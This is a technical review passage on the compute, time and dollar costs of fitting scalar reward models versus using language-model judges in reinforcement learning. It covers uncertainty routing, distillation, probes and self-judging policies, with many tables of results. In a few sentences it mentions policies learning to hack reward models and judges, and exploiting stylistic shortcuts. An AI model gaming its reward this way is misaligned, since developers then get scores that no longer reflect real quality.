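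An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. An NVIDIA A100, a common GPU for AI training, can load about 2,000 GB per second. The GPU has to load the whole model for each token it writes, so one token takes at least 8 milliseconds and 1,000 tokens take at least 8 seconds. Reading 1,000 tokens requires the same number of operations but takes only about a twentieth of a second at the GPU's top speed.

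Judging many rollouts together closes much of this gap, since the GPU can load the weights once to generate the next token of every judgment. But each unfinished judgment occupies memory, which limits how many the GPU can handle at once, and the longest ones keep running after the rest have finished.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compares two judges, each with 8 billion parameters, to measure how the length of a judgment affects the time it takes. One writes its reasoning in words, taking about 660 steps per judgment, and the other reasons in compressed internal vectors, taking about 74. On 716 chat examples with five judgments each, the first judge took 540 seconds on eight GPUs and the second took 88, so cutting the steps by a factor of nine made judging about six times faster. Software had an even larger effect, since the first judge took 8,196 seconds to do the same work without a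 system designed for serving language models quickly.

Shorter written reasoning saves time, but it can make the judge less accurate and easier to hack. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate reasoning of different lengths.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
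| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Asking for several judgments in one call could also reduce the cost, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that this generally made the judgments worse and less useful for training.

### GPU-hours in a real experiment

Liu and colleagues list the hardware and approximate duration of each stage of the same experiment, so these estimates can be checked against those figures. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

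| Stage | A100 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge to imitate the reference judge | 8 | 20–30 | 160–240 |
| Training the judge with GRPO | 32 | 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
| Serving the judge during one policy run | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |
| Training the policy | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |

Training the reasoning judge took 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or 9% to 17% of the total for a single policy. Serving it took as many GPUs as training the policy, for just as long. The team trained several policies against each judge, so training the judge took a smaller share of the overall total, which would be 3% to 6% with three policies.

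The non-reasoning judges are more like scalar reward models, since they learn to output only a score. They were trained with one or two passes through the training data and no GRPO. At the same speed per pass, this would take 80 to 160 GPU-hours, at most about 4% of the GPU-hours used to train the policy.

Training other judges has taken similar amounts of compute. *REAL* (2026) lists 100 to 800 GPU-hours for four ways of training a 7-billion-parameter judge and 500 GPU-hours for a 32-billion-parameter judge, though the GPUs differed.

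*RoboJev* (2026), a study of a judge for robot videos, gives a rental price of $2.69 an hour for an H100. The H100 is newer than the A100 and usually costs more, so its price is a reasonable upper estimate for the A100. At this price, training Liu's judge would cost about $2,150 to $4,100, serving it for one run $10,300, and training the policy another $10,300.

These figures leave out the reference judge's labeling, and the GPU-hours also exclude preliminary experiments and the repeated evaluation of policies. The judge labeled about 164,000 examples and could write up to 8,192 tokens for each. Even at that length, the labels would cost about $340 at the highest self-hosted price in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Human labels at $0.67 each would have cost about $110,000, more than four times as much as all the computing in the table.

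The paper doesn't specify whether its batch size of 1,024 counts rollouts or prompts with eight rollouts each. If it counts prompts, the run produced 9.8 million rollouts instead of 1.23 million, and scoring them would take eight times as many operations as in the worked example. The operations needed for reward fitting would not increase.

With the same hardware, policy training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise judge, so Liu and colleagues gave up on larger pairwise experiments. Eight rollouts need 28 comparisons instead of eight judgments, and each comparison requires reading two responses.

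### Memory and waiting time

A scorer occupies GPU memory throughout the run, even when idle. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces computation but not memory. NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter judge for its 30-billion-parameter Nano policy uses about 22 billion parameters per token, but storing all of them at two bytes each takes 470 GB. Holding the model therefore requires at least six 80 GB GPUs, and generating judgments takes additional memory.

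Training also has to wait for the scores. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training policies to write interactive educational web pages, with a judge that looks at each page. A judge call took an average of 33–38 seconds for pages from a 4-billion-parameter policy and 60–63 seconds for pages from a 27-billion-parameter one, which was most of the time needed to score a page.

Developers can hide some of the delay by having the policy write its next rollouts while the judge scores the last ones. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested a similar method on policies that learn to operate a computer, with the judge assessing rollouts while they were still running. Waiting for the judge took up most of the training time that wasn't spent running the policy and its computer environment.

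Overlapping the work saves time, but the judge needs enough GPUs to handle peak load. CogEvol needed a server that could handle about 640 simultaneous judge calls. Prices per judgment often exclude the cost of this spare capacity. The RoboJev judge takes about a quarter of a second per answer, which works out to $0.0002, but that estimate excludes queueing and idle GPUs.

### How cheap a trained scorer can be

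In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compared a small trained reward model with a larger general judge. They used each one to score answers to science questions against a list of criteria, and to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with the same settings.

The trained model was a "probe", a small classifier that used the internal state of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability that a response met a criterion. The language model read the question, the response and one criterion, but did not have to write a verdict. Only the classifier needed training, and its training data was 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost $2.43. The general judge was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote its verdicts.

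| | Trained probe, 1.7B | General judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of labels | $2.43 | None |
| Total judging time | 2.3 hours | 25 hours |
| Duration of the whole run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

Skipping reward model fitting saved $2.43 but added almost 23 hours of judging. The whole run took only 26% longer, because many judge calls ran in parallel and generating responses and training the policy took time with either method. For a developer who rents separate GPUs for judging, the main effect would be a higher bill.

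The quality comparison needs more caution because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and scored the final policies, which may have given the probe an advantage. There is some independent evidence that the policy trained with the probe improved. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with known answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred its responses to those of the untrained policy in 72 of 100 cases. Neither test included the policy trained with the general judge.

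The probe also needed few labels. On a separate set of stored responses, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.77 after training on 50 questions and 0.83 after 1,000, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts scored 0.61. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses a related method. A judge scores the training data once against a rubric, and five small probes learn to predict those scores. The reward model then runs without the rubric or any written reasoning.

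### When more judging is worth the computing

Money spent on judging could also pay for more responses. Singhi and colleagues compared these two uses on mathematics and science problems. With majority voting, a model writes many solutions and the most common answer wins. With generative verification, it writes fewer solutions, a judge checks each one several times, and the solution with the best average verdict wins. The team measured the cost of verification as:

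cost = S × (1 + λV)

Writing S solutions and checking each one V times takes S(1 + λV) units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to write one solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The trained judge's checks could be twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Writing eight solutions and checking each 32 times takes 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 units, which is enough to write 520 solutions and take a vote.

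Verification was more accurate than voting when both used the same number of solutions, but less accurate when both used the same amount of computing, unless that amount was very large. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, verification needed eight times as much computing to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verification needed four times as much to match voting on harder problems and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%. Verification helped most on difficult problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

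The experiments involved choosing among finished solutions, not training a policy. Voting works only when answers can match exactly, so it can't replace a judge for essays or ordinary conversation. The comparison between judges applies more widely, though. A judge that was only prompted needed up to 16 times as much computing as a trained one to reach the same accuracy. A developer who skips the judge's training may therefore need more computing later for longer or repeated judgments.

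### The break-even point

Let F be the fixed cost of reward fitting, including labels. Let s be the cost of scoring one policy run with the scalar model, and j the cost with a general judge. For n runs, the scalar model costs F + n × s in total and the judge costs n × j. The judge is cheaper as long as:

n < F / (j − s)

In the worked example, the 8-billion-parameter judge has used more total computing than the scalar model after 0.96 / (3.94 − 1.97), or about half a policy run. The 37-billion-parameter judge reaches that point after only 6% of a run. If the smaller judge writes 200 tokens per judgment instead of 1,000, it gets there after about 2.4 runs, and with 43 tokens after about 11.

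Adding the price of labels changes the result even more. The table compares two general judges, one that costs $10,300 per run to serve, like Liu's, and one that uses GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI charges $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written for that model, so reading 1,000 tokens and writing another 1,000 for each of 1.23 million rollouts would cost about $232,000. The fixed costs include $300 for training the reward model, a rough estimate based on the speed of Liu's judge training.

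| Labels for reward fitting | Fixed cost | Break-even, self-hosted judge | Break-even, GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public data | $300 | 0.03 runs | Under 0.01 runs |
| 100,000 AI labels at $0.06 | $6,300 | 0.6 runs | 0.03 runs |
| 100,000 human labels at $0.67 | $67,300 | 6.5 runs | 0.3 runs |
| A $500,000 vendor contract | $500,300 | 48 runs | 2.2 runs |

The calculation treats scalar scoring as free, so the true break-even points are somewhat higher. It also assumes both reward sources produce equally good policies, which is often untrue. Liu's untrained 4-billion-parameter judge barely improved the policy trained with it, while Whitehouse's general 32-billion-parameter judge did better than every scalar model in the same experiment.

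Reward fitting is a bottleneck when a project needs new human labels and will use them for only a few runs. At the prices above, one human label costs as much as about 80 judgments from the self-hosted judge. A small project would pay $6,700 for 10,000 human labels, while the judge could score 50,000 rollouts for about $420. A company with many such projects, each with different standards for a good response, would save on each project.

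Frequent retraining has the same effect, because the developer pays the fixed cost again each time. If every new policy needs 100,000 fresh human labels, a general judge that costs $10,300 per run remains much cheaper no matter how many policies the developer trains. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists retraining as an added burden for reward models that score each step of a solution, because policies often learn to hack them.

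A judge is also cheaper if the company already serves it for other purposes and that deployment has spare capacity, because the company then pays only for the extra judgments.

Where none of these conditions applies, a developer can still avoid human labels by having the judge label the training pairs once and fitting a scalar model to those labels. If the 37-billion-parameter judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each of the 100,000 pairs, labeling takes about 2.2 × 10^19 operations. Fitting the scalar model and using it for one policy run brings the total to 5.1 × 10^19, compared with 18.2 × 10^19 when the judge scores every rollout. The scalar model can be reused for further runs at 2 × 10^19 operations each, as long as it stays accurate on responses that the judge never labeled.

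## Can a cheap reward model and an expensive judge share the work?

A reward model and a judge can share the work. On accuracy tests, the combination gets most of the judge's benefit and takes about half as long, but the benefit in policy training has been much smaller. Some designs send only the difficult comparisons to the judge. In others, the judge labels data once, and a reward model learns from the labels. Both designs still require developers to fit a reward model.

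### Sending unfamiliar pairs to the judge

Xu and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1, a general judge, with a pairwise reward model of 8 billion parameters. The small model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs one number, an estimate of how much better the first response is. The team trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs, showing it each pair in both orders.

The system needs to detect when the small model is likely to be wrong. A pair unlike anything in the training data is a better sign of this than a preference close to 50–50, which may mean that people really are divided, and a stronger judge can't change that. The team used a spectral-normalized Gaussian process to measure how unlike the training data a pair was.

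The network first turns the prompt and both responses into a list of 4,096 numbers. A constraint on its last block helps to keep dissimilar inputs apart. A fixed random transformation then converts the list into a set of features, φ, and learned weights combine these into a raw preference, g. After training, the team ran the data through the frozen model once more to build a matrix, Σ, which records the features that the training pairs covered. For a new pair, the model calculates:

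uncertainty u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀΣφ)

preference = g / u

The term φᵀΣφ is small when many training pairs had similar features and larger when few did, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. If g is 1.5, the predicted chance that the first response is preferred is 82% when u is 1 and about 74% when u is 1.4.

Disagreement between reward models is a less reliable sign of uncertainty when the models are pointwise Bradley–Terry models, because preference data determine only the gap between two responses' scores. Two such models may score the same response at 2.0 and 12.0 and still agree about every preference, because their zero points differ. A pairwise model avoids this problem by estimating the gap directly.

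When u is below a chosen threshold, the system uses the small model's number. Otherwise, it sends the pair to R1 and converts the verdict to +2 if the first response is better, −2 if the second is better, and 0 for a tie. A rollout's advantage is the average of its gaps with the other rollouts for the same prompt.

Suppose the small model scores rollout A above B by 0.6, above C by 1.1 and above D by 0.4. The advantage of A is 0.7, so training makes A more likely. If the comparison with D is uncertain and R1 prefers D, the 0.4 is replaced by −2. The advantage of A then falls to −0.1, and training makes A slightly less likely. R1's verdict is scored as two points whether D is slightly better or far better.

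### How much accuracy routing recovers

Xu and colleagues tested several thresholds on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench's hard subset consists of difficult chat questions, and RM-Bench's consists of pairs in which the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Test | Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy | Hard subset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 73.8% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 76.8% | 245 s |
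| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 85.8% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 44.9% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 49.2% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 78.9% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to R1 recovered 86% of the difference between the two models. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% recovered 69% of the difference overall, but only 60% on the hard subset. The shortfall must come mainly from pairs that weren't sent to R1. The small model scored below chance on the hard subset, so it often preferred the worse response for its style, and it evidently did so on many pairs that looked familiar. Measuring unfamiliarity misses these pairs because the model learned the bias from its training data.

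Choosing pairs by uncertainty still worked better than choosing them at random. R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the fairest comparison holds time constant. On RewardBench, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, and random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

The times depend heavily on the setup, because the team used a hosted copy of R1 that accepted 200 requests per minute. At that rate, judging every RewardBench pair takes at least 15 minutes. A faster service would reduce the full judge's time.

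### A smaller gain in policy training

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies on 19,456 prompts. Four rollouts per prompt gave six pairs to compare, or about 117,000 pairs per run. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for length.

| Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.28% |
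| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Training with the small model alone raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points, and adding 21,363 calls to R1 raised it by another 1.7. That second gain is small for so many calls to a much larger model, and it may be partly chance. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and the policy trained with 6.4% random routing did worse than the one trained without R1. But uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both tests, which is better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. Language models graded both tests, so the scores have the same weakness as other judge-based evaluations.

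No run sent every pair to R1, so it is unclear whether the router missed pairs where R1 would have helped or whether R1 would have made little difference for this policy.

A threshold of 1.30 sent over 40% of pairs to R1 on both accuracy tests, but only 9% of rollout pairs during training. The rollouts apparently resembled the small model's training data much more closely than the test responses did. This kept the number of calls manageable. At the lowest threshold, a batch of 1,536 comparisons needed about 280 calls, which the hosted service could accept in under a minute and a half. But the large gains on the accuracy tests came from sending R1 a much larger share of pairs than it judged during policy training.

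### One model that reasons only when needed

A single model can also serve as both the reward model and the judge. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs. They first used the Bradley–Terry loss to teach each model to answer "A" or "B" immediately. They then added the word "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to reason before answering, and used GRPO to reward correct verdicts.

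In use, the model reads a pair once and calculates the probability of each possible first word. Two measurements determine whether it stops there:

- **The gap between "A" and "B".** Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a gap of 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.4 have a gap of only 0.2.
- **Leakage to other words.** If words other than "A" and "B" receive noticeable probability, the model is less certain how to answer.

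The 8-billion-parameter model reasons only if the gap is below 0.642 and the leakage is high enough to indicate doubt. The reasoning prompt differs by just one word, so the model doesn't have to process the pair again.

On an A100 processing one pair at a time, an immediate answer took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds, so each skipped explanation saves almost 27 seconds. The results below come from a separate measurement and are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

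| 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer only | 77.6% | Not measured in this test |
| Reasons when uncertain | 84.3% | 19.1 s |
| Always reasons | 84.2% | 26.1 s |

Selective reasoning used 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less time, with no loss of accuracy. The time saving was largest where the questions were easiest, at 44% on RewardBench compared with 9.5% on JudgeBench.

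The gates tend to trigger reasoning, which explains both the accuracy and the modest token saving. The model reasoned about 61% of the 14,632 pairs. In 1,523 cases the immediate answer was wrong and reasoning would have corrected it, and the gates triggered reasoning in all but 64 of them. Using only the gap between "A" and "B" saved 36.5% of the tokens on RM-Bench instead of 22.3%, but accuracy fell by one point compared with always reasoning.

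On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 of the model's immediate verdicts but also turned 127 correct ones into errors. A gate that always chose correctly between the immediate and reasoned verdicts would score 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the actual gates, so better routing could improve accuracy as well as save compute.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a 14-billion-parameter model. The model first answers "A" or "B", stops if that letter is at least 148 times as probable as the other, and otherwise reasons before giving its final verdict. To keep the model from simply justifying its first answer, the researchers trained it on each pair twice, once with "A" as a forced first answer and once with "B". One of the two was always wrong, so the model had to learn to change its verdict. Average accuracy on the same three tests was 76.8% without reasoning, 81.1%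 with selective reasoning and 82.9% with reasoning every time, so skipping some of the reasoning did lower accuracy here.

Neither paper reports using these models to train a policy, and selective reasoning may still be too slow for that. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons. At 19 seconds each, they would take nearly nine minutes if run one after another, though processing many pairs together would be faster.

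The confidence thresholds could also become unreliable during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that about 80% of the responses a reward model scores at 0.8 should be correct, and that this should stay true as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues set their thresholds on stored pairs, which can't show whether a policy will learn to write responses that the reward model misjudges with high confidence.

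A reward model trained on more preference data can be nearly as accurate without any reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model averaged 83.2%, 1.1 points below their own model. Both were built from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Copying a judge into a scalar model

Even occasional calls to a judge can be too expensive for a large training run. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On its hardest cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, but judging the full test set once cost about $100. The best judge that cost less than $3 was right 57.0% of the time. The paper concludes that frontier judges are too expensive for the millions of calls in a reinforcement learning run and introduces a cheaper trained reward model.

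The judge can instead label a set of training pairs once, and the scalar reward model then learns from those labels. This is a simple form of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this loses. They collected four language models' responses to 10,000 prompts and had GPT-4o choose between the responses. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the verdicts, using both the simple method and an improved one.

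| | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Scalar model, simple distillation | 70.3% | 91.9% | 13.6% |
| Scalar model, improved distillation | 79.5% | 86.4% | 32.2% |

The model trained by simple distillation beat GPT-4o on pairs in which the better response also had the more elaborate style, but it was wrong on 86% of the pairs in which the better response had the plainer style. It had apparently learned which styles GPT-4o usually prefers instead of the reasons for GPT-4o's judgments. Responses from different language models differ in length and formatting, so style was an easy shortcut.

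The improved method removes much of that shortcut. GPT-4o makes the smallest edit that would fix the rejected response. If a response says that L[0] gives the last item of a Python list, for example, the corrected version changes only L[0] to L[−1]. GPT-4o also scores both versions, and the scalar model learns to reproduce the gap:

loss = [(r(better) − r(worse)) − (s(better) − s(worse))]²

Here r is the scalar model's score and s is GPT-4o's. The scores preserve some information about how much better one response is than the other, which a verdict of "A" or "B" discards. A further term trains the scalar model to keep predicting GPT-4o's text, so that it retains its general knowledge of language.

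The improved scalar model also produced better policies. With GRPO and one set of prompts, a Llama 3 8B policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.9% to 17.9% with simple distillation and to 20.1% with the improved method. However, GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and graded the policies, so the scores may partly reflect how well the policies learned its preferences. The experiments also don't include a policy trained on rewards directly from GPT-4o, so they don't show how much policy quality is lost through distillation.

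### Turning the judge into programs

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had a language model write its judging criteria as ordinary computer programs. Their system, PAJAMA, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short Python programs. Each one scores a response on one of ten qualities, such as relevance, clarity or logical structure, using features like word overlap and sentence length. PAJAMA then uses up to 500 labeled pairs to select the most accurate programs and learn how much weight to give each one's vote. Between 8 and 21 programs remain, depending on the dataset.

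Across five sets of preference pairs, the programs were right 78.1% of the time, close to the 79.7% for a general judge with 13 billion parameters. They judged 439 pairs per second, 47 times as many as that judge. But much of this accuracy came from two datasets with labels from GPT-4. On MultiPref, which has human labels, the programs scored 72.2%.

PAJAMA can also send uncertain pairs to a language model. With a weak judge, the combination is more accurate than either part alone. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was right 81.6% of the time when it judged every pair. Sending it only the most uncertain 42% of pairs raised overall accuracy to 82.2% and more than doubled the speed. With a stronger judge, the combination is faster but less accurate than the judge alone. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.8% when the same share of pairs was routed to it.

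To distill the programs, Huang and colleagues used them to label 20,000 pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter scalar model on the labels. Writing the programs cost $7.21, while GPT-4 labels for the same pairs cost an estimated $364. On RewardBench, the model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8%, compared with 52.2% for the one trained on GPT-4's. With a second dataset, the scores were 61.6% and 57.5%. All four scores are poor, since guessing gives 50%. On new pairs from the same datasets, however, the model trained on GPT-4's labels was more accurate by five to seven points.

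The saving is therefore real but small compared with the thousands of dollars a policy run can cost, and the resulting reward models are too weak to recommend. The programs' main advantage may be that developers can read and correct them. Adding headings, bullet points and emojis to a response changed 23.1% of the verdicts, which fell to 13.7% after a coding agent removed the bonuses for such formatting. The paper doesn't test what happens during policy training, when a policy would have many more chances to find such weaknesses.

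### The scalar model as a cache

A language-model judge reasons about a set of responses once, and a scalar model distilled from its judgments then reproduces its preferences with little compute.

A scalar model returns a number even for responses unlike any the judge has evaluated, whereas an ordinary cache signals when it has no stored result. Xu and colleagues' uncertainty estimate partly addresses this by identifying the pairs that need a new verdict. They suggest adding those verdicts to the small model's training data to update it as the policy changes, but they haven't tested this. Without updates, the small model's scores can go out of date, just as trained judges lose accuracy on newer models' answers.

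Developers with enough computing power can do without a low-compute reward model, as the makers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 do. Other developers still have reason to use one, which means they still have to fit it. Every such model described here learned from stored preference pairs before it could score a rollout. A judge can replace the people who label those pairs, though existing labels still helped in *RM-Distiller*. When the team kept only pairs on which GPT-4o agreed with an existing preference label, the improved scalar model's RewardBench score rose from 79.5% to 83.6%.

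## Can reinforcement learning start without first fitting a reward model?

Reinforcement learning can start without a fitted reward model. In 2023, researchers at Google trained small policies directly on scores from a general language-model judge, and people preferred the results to those of policies trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. But the best-known systems that have since dropped the scalar reward model still train their judges on stored preferences or scores, so they have moved or reduced reward fitting rather than eliminated it.

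### From AI labels to direct scores

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with AI labels but kept the reward model. A language model compared pairs of responses and chose the less harmful one. Anthropic then fitted a preference model, its name for a scalar reward model, and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy at least as harmless as one trained on human harmlessness labels. The preference model still needed people because it learned from both human and AI labels.

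In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google first used a similar method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A general-purpose PaLM 2 model compared pairs of responses, and the team fitted a reward model to its choices.

Direct RLAIF doesn't fit a reward model. Instead, a language-model judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the judge's expected score, rescaled to the range −1 to 1, so an expected score of 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

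The team tried this mainly because a fitted reward model becomes outdated. It learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's responses then change during training. Developers can periodically collect new labels and fit a new reward model, but this takes time. A general judge was never fitted to the old responses.

The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the newly trained policy's responses with those of the supervised policy it started from. The table shows how often they preferred the newly trained policy.

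| Source of the reward | Fitted reward model | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Yes | 73% | 64% |
| Labels from a large judge | Yes | 71% | 63% |
| Labels from a small judge | Yes | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a small judge | No | 74% | 66% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the judge and the policy were the same size in both. Evaluators comparing summaries from these two policies side by side preferred those from the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time. The team suggests that some of the judge's knowledge is lost when a reward model learns from its labels, and that the reward model's staleness also hurts performance. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

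Nobody compared direct scores with human labels side by side, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate. Win rates of 74% and 73% against the same opponent imply that people would choose the summaries from direct scoring about 51% of the time. The estimate for helpful dialogue is about 52%, so both comparisons are effectively ties.

These results deserve more weight than many of the later ones because people graded the policies. A policy that had only learned to score well with language-model judges would not have done so well with human graders. The graders may have favored longer responses, which reinforcement learning tends to produce. The team corrected for length when evaluating the policies trained with fitted reward models, and those policies still beat the supervised policy.

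The small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the large judge. Yet training on the small judge's direct scores produced a policy that did as well against the supervised policy as any other in the table. Here again, accuracy on stored pairs was a poor guide to how well a judge would work in training. But the policies were small models from 2023 with a lot of room for improvement, and a judge this weak might not help a stronger policy.

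The PaLM 2 judges were also unusually free of earlier preference training, since they had been instruction-tuned but never trained with reinforcement learning. Most general judges today are chat models that their developers have already trained on human preferences. A project that uses one can skip fitting its own reward model, but it still benefits from the developer's preference training.

### An adapter still needs training

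Agnihotri and Pandey use a frozen 7-billion-parameter judge with a one-line rubric, six examples and a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Without the adapter, it would be a general judge, and there would be no reward model to fit.

LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

adapted W = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters. W then holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Developers normally set B to zero at the start, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. To improve the judge, the adapter has to be trained on examples before the judge scores its first rollout.

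*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts reward fitting as the first of the two phases of RLHF. The paper trains adapters in this phase, which it calls "reward model training."

An adapter reduces the computing needed to fit a reward model, but not necessarily the data. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (November 2026) reports training an adapter on 95,017 stored preference pairs, using a server with only two GPUs. Agnihotri and Pandey's abstract doesn't name the data behind their adapter, so it is unclear how much labeling the method saves. Their proposal makes more sense as a lower-compute way to fit a reward model than as a way to avoid fitting one.

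The evidence from policy training also has problems. A 7-billion-parameter policy reportedly reached 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the best DPO baseline, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8%. But every GSM8K problem has a known answer, so a short program could have supplied the reward. The result doesn't show whether the judge would work for essays or conversation, where developers do need a reward model.

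A score of 92% also means little without the policy's score before training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists GSM8K scores of 90.8%, 91.1% and 92.6% for three of DeepSeek's base models, none of which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone can therefore bring a model to this level on GSM8K, although all three models are far larger than Agnihotri and Pandey's policy.

The baseline is also hard to interpret, because the abstract doesn't make clear which test produced the 61.8%. If it is a GSM8K score, the baseline was weak for its size, since DeepSeek's 90.8% came from a model that uses only 13 billion parameters for each token. If it comes from a different test, comparing it with 92% is meaningless. In either case, the two policies differ in size and training method, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge.

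Wang's GSM8K experiment is the closest to a replication. In it, rewards from a general judge of the same size didn't improve a small policy, but rewards for correct answers did. Wang's judge had no adapter and didn't reason before its verdict, so the experiment doesn't refute Agnihotri and Pandey's result, but it suggests that a judge of this size needs more than a prompt. To find out whether an adapter is enough, researchers would have to train the same policy separately with rewards from the judge, a scalar reward model and the correct answers.

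### Policies that judge themselves

Some large developers have dropped the separate reward model by having the policy judge its own responses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early, partial version of this, in which the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, using several votes for each judgment. Taking the majority of six votes raised its RewardBench accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%, compared with 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o at the time. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning, safety and difficult chat questions, and voting made no difference on ordinary chat.

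Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made self-judging a larger part of the training of Kimi K2 in 2025. A program checks K2's answers in mathematics and competitive coding. For tasks such as writing a research report, which no program can check, the model "acts as its own critic", according to Kimi's announcement.

According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained the critic to judge responses, using a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, places this step in supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. Moonshot therefore still fits a reward, but it uses the preference data to train the same network that later generates the responses instead of a separate reward model.

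During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt and the critic compares them in pairs. It applies three sets of criteria:

- **Core rubrics** describe the main behavior that Moonshot wants, such as clear and relevant answers.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** forbid particular bad habits, such as opening with a compliment to the user.
- **Human-annotated rubrics** contain criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of prompts.

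DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026. It still uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, but it no longer uses scalar reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy judges rollouts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and respond at the same time.

Training one model both to answer prompts and to judge answers is fairly simple in principle. Developers can present a preference pair as a question whose right answer is "A" or "B", and GRPO can reward the right letter just as it rewards the right answer to a math problem. These questions are mixed in with the other training prompts, so developers don't have to fit a reward model first. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't detail its own procedure, but it mentions "rubric-guided" training data and a small, varied set of human annotations.

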